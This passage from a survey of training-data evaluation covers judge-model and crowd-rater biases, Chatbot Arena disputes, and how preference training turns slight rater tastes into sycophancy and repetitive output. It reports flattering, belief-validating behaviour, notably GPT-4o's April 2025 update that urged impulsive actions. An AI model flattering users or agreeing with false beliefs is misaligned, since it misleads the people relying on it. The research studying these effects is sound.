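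Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If two models have equal ratings and one answer is longer by one unit of the rescaled measure, the formula gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, each adding less than one percentage point to the chance of winning. These coefficients were two to four times as large when LMSYS left length out of the formula. Much of the apparent preference for formatting was therefore a preference for longer answers.

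Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o mini from sixth place to eleventh in the ranking and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, and raised Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Style therefore partly explains why small models had ranked so high, which had puzzled some people.

Neither correction separates padding from useful detail. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Removing the effect of length also removes some of that benefit. Correction could therefore give too low a score to a dataset that teaches a model to explain its reasoning, though without correction a dataset that teaches a model to ramble could score too high.

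### Judges that favour their own style

Dubois and colleagues also briefly tested how much judge models favour their own text by having three models judge the same answers. Each row of the table shows the tested models' length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo according to one judge.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
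| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges put the models in the same order, and Mistral Large ranked two competitors above itself. Dubois and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards their own answers, but that this bias is often smaller than the real differences between models. Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but it scored every other model higher too, including GPT-3.5 Turbo (by 9.6 points). Its bias towards itself may therefore be only a few points.

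That is reassuring for a leaderboard of very different models, but less so for comparisons of datasets, where a few points often separate first place from second and one dataset may contain text the judge generated. Ruozhiba's trick questions are the clearest case, because GPT-4 wrote the answers and a later GPT model graded the result.

### Wrong facts and sarcastic answers

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested whether judges give enough weight to facts. They used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They made one kind of change at a time to all the answers from one tuned Llama-3-8B model and measured how much the model's score fell.

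| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 50 would thus drop to 43.5 if every answer contained an important error, and to 2 if every answer had a sarcastic tone. Feuer and colleagues told the judge to consider correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, but not how to weigh them. They argue that the judge weighted them in its own way, which was badly wrong for an assistant.

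The comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers made each wrong answer by changing a single fact, whereas GPT-4o mini rewrote the entire answer to make it sarcastic. A person might also prefer a long, pleasant answer with one mistake to an obnoxious one. But the loss of only 13% is still worrying, because the errors could be serious, such as changing "always" to "never".

They also found that, across models, the judge's style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall scores, compared with 0.88 for its correctness scores. This is weaker evidence, because a judge that first decided which answer it liked and then gave that answer a high style score would produce the same correlation.

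Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. It has more than 150,000 questions, all with reference answers. They used it to compare Llama-3-8B models trained on public datasets.

| Training data | Examples | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
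| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The judge preferred Magpie by a wide margin, but the Tülu mixture came first on all three checkable measures. Training the Magpie model further on preference data raised its judged score from 18.0 to 40.8 and its safety score from 43.9 to 48.9, but lowered its knowledge score from 23.6 to 21.8.

The researchers conclude from a wider set of models that a dataset's size and the variety of its prompts predict these checkable scores better than the method of curation does. They present this as evidence against LIMA. However, they compared existing datasets, so the large ones differed from the small ones in many ways besides size, and models usually train for longer on large datasets. Magpie is the largest of the three in the table and comes last on two of the measures. The effect of variety is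 also hard to separate from that of size, because the two broad datasets that did best overall were the largest, at three and four million examples. In mathematics, a specialist set of 860,000 examples did about as well as either.

They also say in their summary that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of ability. But in their comparison of eight leading models, the correlation with HELM, a large collection of standard tests, was 0.68 for Chatbot Arena and 0.40 for Arena-Hard. With only eight models, the true value behind the 0.68 could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.9. The results show that judge scores are a poor substitute for checkable tests, but they do not show that the two are unrelated.

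### Crowd workers, experts and models

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared how crowd workers, experts and judge models rated the same flawed answers. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, language mistakes and factual errors, and corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, to deal with stress.

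The judges were 377 crowd workers with excellent records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude-1. Wu and Aji turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings. The table shows five of the twelve kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
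| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Based on crowd workers' ratings, a correct answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 83% based on experts' ratings. Crowd workers even rated long answers with major errors above short, entirely correct ones.

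GPT-4 was better than either group at rejecting major errors, with an implied rate of 97%. But both GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated correct answers in poor English below answers with major errors, while the experts preferred the correct answers by a wide margin. A developer who used GPT-4 to choose between a fluent chatbot's answers and those of knowledgeable people writing in a second language could easily pick the wrong set.

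The expert ratings are less precise than the others because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The experts also had no special knowledge of the subjects, so the study shows the value of careful readers more than that of specialists. The experts' ratings agreed only slightly more than chance with those of crowd workers (0.08) and GPT-4 (0.09), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judge models agreed with each other much more (0.51), so a second judge model may repeat the first one's mistakes instead of correcting them.

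Wu and Aji recommend rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Doing so made GPT-4 noticeably better at penalising factual errors but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

### The 2025 disputes over Chatbot Arena

A popular leaderboard also gives developers a reason to train for it. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. That rating came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. When the site's operators added the version that people could download, it came 32nd. They said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and they changed their rules.

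Later that month, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a broader criticism of the site. They reported that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Publishing only the best result can raise a score by luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured rating had a standard error of ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes after release would shrink the error, but by then the inflated score would already have brought the model publicity.

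The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. To measure the effect of this data, they trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the site, but did not improve scores on MMLU. The site's operators disputed several of the figures and said that any developer could test versions before release.

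Regardless of who was right about the rules, the experiment matters for comparing datasets because it shows that conversations from Chatbot Arena look like excellent training data on a test made from Chatbot Arena, but ordinary on a test of knowledge.

LMArena's operators also extended style control after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that adds controls for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Each addition removes one known way to win votes, but developers can then look for others.

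### Judging in 2026

The site, now called Arena, remains influential. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), so the site now has a commercial stake in the field it ranks. In the week ending November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 24 points means that voters would prefer the first model's answer about 53% of the time. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of one another. The report warns that the votes reflect users' preferences and are not a test of absolute ability.

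Judge models have become far more capable since the early studies, but they still show the same biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can read images as well as text. Some changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, some strongly favoured long answers, and judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that this preference can extend to a whole family of related models, so a different model from the same company may not be a neutral judge.

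This bias is hard to measure exactly. A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Researchers need another measure of quality, such as a known correct answer, to distinguish bias from a real difference in quality. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends swapping the order of the answers and averaging the results, checking a judge's verdicts against those of human experts before relying on the judge, and letting it reply "Unknown" when it lacks evidence.

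### A fairer comparison

To test whether experts or a chatbot write better training answers, a developer should have both answer the same prompts, since different prompts could explain a difference in the results. The developer should then train copies of one base model on each set of answers, with the same number of response tokens and updates. Many published comparisons don't match the amount of training. Models trained on LIMA, for example, often received a small fraction of the training that their competitors did.

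Measuring the effect of length requires two versions of the experiment. In the first, the experts and the chatbot write as they normally would, which measures what a developer would get from each source. In the second, both write to the same target length for each prompt. If the chatbot's advantage disappears in the second version, its answers probably won in the first because they were longer.

The developer should repeat each training run with several random seeds and report the spread, since a single good result can be due to chance. The number of test prompts also matters. With 800 prompts and one verdict on each, chance can move a win rate by about 3.5 points in either direction, so a 52% win rate would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

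The judge model should come from a company whose models wrote none of the training answers, and it should see each pair of answers in both orders. The developer should publish the win rate with and without the correction for length, because each can mislead in a different direction. People who know the subject should also check a random sample of answers for errors, without knowing which model wrote them. They should decide whether each answer is acceptable before they say which they prefer.

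The comparison also needs tests with checkable answers. The developer should report each test's score separately and not average it with the judge's score. The scoring software should accept a correct answer in any reasonable wording, and the developer should count formatting failures separately from wrong answers. In the SCAR experiments, training on a weak chatbot's answers raised the model's judged win rate while its programming score fell. A combined score could have hidden that drop.

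## Who ranks the answers, and the voice that results

Voters and judge models can mislead a researcher who compares finished models. Their preferences have a more lasting effect when developers train on them, because the model then learns to write the kind of answer its raters choose. The rater may be a crowd worker, a specialist, a chatbot user or another model. When two answers are about equally good, raters choose by taste, and training can turn even a weak shared taste into a consistent feature of the model's writing.

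### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters see many pairs of equally correct and helpful answers, one long and one short, and choose the long one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits these choices scores the long answer higher by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this problem, which amounts to

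$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$ is the probability afterwards, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the model wrote long and short answers equally often before reinforcement learning, the odds of a long one become $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1.

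| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' preference exactly. With a weight of 0.1, it almost never writes a short answer, although raters chose short answers 40% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and real answers differ in more than length.

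Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the same example, this method picks a long answer whenever at least one of the answers is long, which happens 94% of the time with four answers. The size of the gap in scores makes no difference, so the result would be the same if raters had chosen the long answer 51% of the time.

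Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They find that the reward depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, so a majority in favour of agreement is not enough to make its reward higher. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine kinds of pair and 2% of the time in a tenth. Each of the nine adds 0.2 to the sum of the log-odds and the tenth subtracts 3.9, so the reward is higher for correcting the user. They also find that training changes little if the model was already nearly certain to agree or to disagree.

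To test whether real reward models favor agreement over correction, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. The experiment started with finished reward models, so it confirms the second half of the mechanism but cannot show that raters' choices caused the preference for agreement.

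### Crowd workers, screened annotators and GPT-4

Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) is the standard example of loose guidelines. Its crowd workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two often conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other, and that training on both largely solved this. The researchers also retrained the assistant about once a week on fresh comparisons, so the workers kept judging answers from models trained on their own earlier choices.

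In HH-RLHF, the person who asked the question also chose between the replies. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes models more sycophantic, because a rater who shares the misconception in the question will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, mostly ranked replies to customers' prompts. Nobody has tested this by having both kinds of rater judge the same pairs of replies.

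NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use more controlled methods. HelpSteer2 (2024) has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and screened annotators graded each response separately for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. HelpSteer3 (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons and used specialists for fields such as programming. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that HelpSteer3 typically has three annotators per item, which is enough to outvote one odd choice but too few to measure how opinion is divided.

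UltraFeedback (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to grade four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. This method is cheap and applies one written standard. A model trained on these grades learns GPT-4's preferences, which came partly from earlier human raters.

Asking separate questions seems to make human labels more consistent. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers judged helpfulness and safety either separately or in one overall choice. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall choice. Some of the disagreement on the overall choice probably came from pairs in which one response was more helpful and the other safer, since workers could agree on both points and still choose differently.

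It is harder to show that better labelling produces a better model. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators labelled comparable sets of preference data under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and a model-written description of each task, including the qualities a good answer should have, the improvement was 1.1 points. This is only weak evidence that guidance helps, because models trained on the different sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, almost as much as the 0.7-point advantage. The experiment also doesn't compare specialists with a crowd, since the same annotators worked under each condition.

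High agreement among raters can also be misleading. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. If a whole team is short of time, for example, everyone may favour the answer that is easiest to skim, and a check on agreement won't detect the problem. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and the clients who order the data, rather than the raters, often decide which values count.

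### Length, layout and flattery in the labels

Votes on Reddit and Chatbot Arena favour longer answers and, to a lesser extent, lists and bold text. Paid raters have similar preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists excessive length, formatting habits, flattery and undue attention to a response's opening words among the common biases in preference data. On *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing chatbots, the operators suspect that speed also affects votes, because a faster reply may seem more fluent or reliable.

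A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, analysed existing human comparisons of responses. It found that, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant, raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. According to the textbook, this bias is harder to remove than a preference for length or formatting because software can count words and bullet points, whereas flattery reflects human tendencies that few labelling instructions mention.

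A reward model may also exaggerate a weak pattern in its training labels before reinforcement learning begins. To check for this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly a feature, such as length, correlated with being chosen in 2,500 human-labelled training examples. It then compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of responses made to differ in that feature. If the reward models favour the feature more than people do, better raters alone will not fix the problem.

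Developers can remove some biases by balancing the training pairs, as LitBench's researchers did with length. They can also correct the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the original model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting ones. Training subtracts $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing response. In the example of long and short answers, the formula gives a penalty of 0.41, which equals the advantage that the raters' choices created. With this penalty, the model goes back to writing long answers half the time.

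The penalty requires software that can recognise agreement, even when it is only implied. It should apply only when the user is wrong, since otherwise it would punish a model for confirming something true. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they point to a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from each response's score when choosing the best of several.

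### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known mistake of this kind was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

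OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong. The update also included other changes, such as one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and each of these had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an early assessment, the company concluded that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

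OpenAI's tests before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

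In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

The episode is good evidence that people can like individual answers from a model whose overall behaviour is bad for them. It is weaker evidence for relying on experts, since OpenAI's testers sensed a problem but didn't identify it. Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over poor behaviour even when user tests looked good.

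### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour the answers that sound most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and link it to psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to trust text that is easy to read. They tested for it in the original HelpSteer dataset, in which people had rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each response was to a base model, Llama 3.1 405B.

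When one response was more predictable than the other by one standard deviation, it had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. This slight preference is almost the same as in the example of long and short answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the more predictable response by about 33. However, equally correct responses can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer, and raters who prefer it for that reason aren't biased.

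A second test covered four other preference datasets, including HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. The preferred response was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a human bias, but GPT-4 made UltraFeedback's choices, so the preference is evidently not limited to human raters. The test also didn't control for correctness, and correct answers may well be more predictable than wrong ones.

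To show what such a bias does, Zhang and colleagues add a term for familiarity to the reward. If $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to a response's log-probability under the base model, training leads to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality and $\pi_0$ is the base model. Suppose a model knows two equally funny jokes about coffee and tells the first 60% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 2, it will tell the first 69% of the time, and if $\gamma$ is 10, 98% of the time. Familiarity breaks the tie between equally good answers, so the effect should be strongest in jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers. (The value of $\alpha$ estimated from HelpSteer, 0.57, doesn't fit directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured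 average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response.)

Trained models can be very repetitive on such tasks. When asked five times for a joke about cars, one model in the study gave the same pun about a fork in the road each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts that called for choosing evenly among several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The researchers attribute this to the training that follows pretraining. On some prompts, the favoured option was more than a million times as likely as the alternative, so no available randomness setting could restore the balance.

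Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for several answers and their probabilities in one request, such as five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when models were asked for one at a time, and larger models benefited more. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers at once without probabilities. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

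Human raters also can't be the whole cause of the repetition. Instruction tuning accounted for most of the loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3. Preference training removed a further 4% of the base model's diversity in the Think version and 23% in the Instruct version. Models had produced much of the preference data. By contrast, versions trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning or preference data, kept an average of 93% of its diversity.

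### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

If many developers train on similar preferences, their models could also come to resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues call this the "Artificial Hivemind". They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times. To compare answers, they converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

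When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When all 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is about 0.1, but any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and roughly a length. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found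 a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The remaining excess similarity is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

They also had a language model label the metaphors about time. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. This refutes the description of two clusters, but the answers still show little variety. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

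Neither study can show whether models are less varied than people, because neither includes human answers to the same requests. The river is a very old metaphor, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of what the crowd workers sent.

The two groups also differ on the remedy. Jiang and colleagues call for solutions in training in the version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, but elsewhere they describe training more mildly as one part of a broader approach. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request helped. One prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that their labelling model could classify.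 The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

### Ratings that keep disagreement

Most preference datasets reduce several opinions to one label. Jiang and colleagues instead collected 25 judgments on each item, 31,250 in all, and found that people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Scores from reward models and judge models matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. Part of this drop is inevitable, because correlations tend to fall when researchers keep only items with similar ratings. The result still matters for training because a reward model has to score every answer, and reinforcement learning will optimize for small score differences that mean nothing to people.

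Two datasets were built to record whose preferences they contain. PRISM (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to information about each person, so a developer can see who preferred which answer. Community Alignment (2025) has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. The paper found that ordinary methods of generating candidate answers produce responses too alike to reveal how people's values differ, so for this dataset the model wrote deliberately different ones.

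If a developer trains one reward model on all of PRISM, its scores will average over people who disagree, even though the dataset keeps their labels separate. To avoid this, the developer has to train separate reward models or give one model information about the user, and then decide whose preferences apply when the user is unknown.

Karouzos and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to test how training affects answers on contested topics. The finished Olmo 3 Think model's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's, one of the largest drops among their 15 tasks. In a separate test, its answers still contradicted one another, which could mean that it expressed several views or was incoherent. The Instruct model's answers became more alike in wording and stance.

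### What professional writers changed

Professional writers and crowd workers have different tastes. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers agreed on seven kinds of fault, including clichés and unnecessary exposition, and none of the three models wrote better than the others. Experts who compared versions of the paragraphs largely preferred those edited by other experts.

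Anthropic's crowd workers had made nearly the opposite choice in 2022. The researchers hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of conversations, and the workers preferred the trained model's replies over the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers advised caution about this result, and the tasks also differed, since these writers were composing helpful replies rather than literary prose. Still, training a model on the workers' choices would have moved it away from the professionals' writing.

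In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), researchers trained reward models on the writers' edits, treating each edited paragraph as better than the original. They report that existing reward models and leading language models did little better than chance at judging writing quality. In a new test on fiction, non-fiction and marketing text, their best reward model agreed with experts 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores it gave the two texts were more than a point apart.

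They also used the edits to train a model that finds weak passages and rewrites them. It produces several edited versions of a draft, and the reward model picks the best. Professionals' judgments supported the reward model's choices, so the writers' work changed the style of the final text. But the method repairs drafts an assistant has already written, and doesn't show that an assistant trained on such edits would write well from the start.

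### Sharper labels or a narrower taste

Experts are most clearly worth paying for when an answer can contain errors that other people miss. A programmer can run the code and a doctor can recognise a dangerous dose, while a crowd worker may reward the more confident answer. For writing, the edit-trained reward model agreed with experts 66% of the time, only slightly above the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

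Small expert groups can also look more consistent than they are. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset of preferences about text, images and other media, a few PhD students did all the rating. Their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers discarded the 15% of examples on which the students could not reach a consensus. *Omni-Reward* argues that using a narrow group mattered less because each comparison came with a written criterion, which left less room for cultural or personal interpretation. This is reasonable for a criterion such as "includes a red car", but for "is funny", the discarded examples may be the ones that show how people's tastes differ.

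The case against having experts rank answers is strongest when several answers are correct. A list of seven faults that professional writers agree on is useful to someone who wants literary prose, but a reader who wants a quick explanation may prefer the exposition that a novelist would cut. A developer can ask specialists whether each answer is correct, ask a much wider group which of the correct answers they prefer, and keep every person's choice. This costs more than collecting a single label, and it will not prevent a uniform voice if training maximises the average preference.
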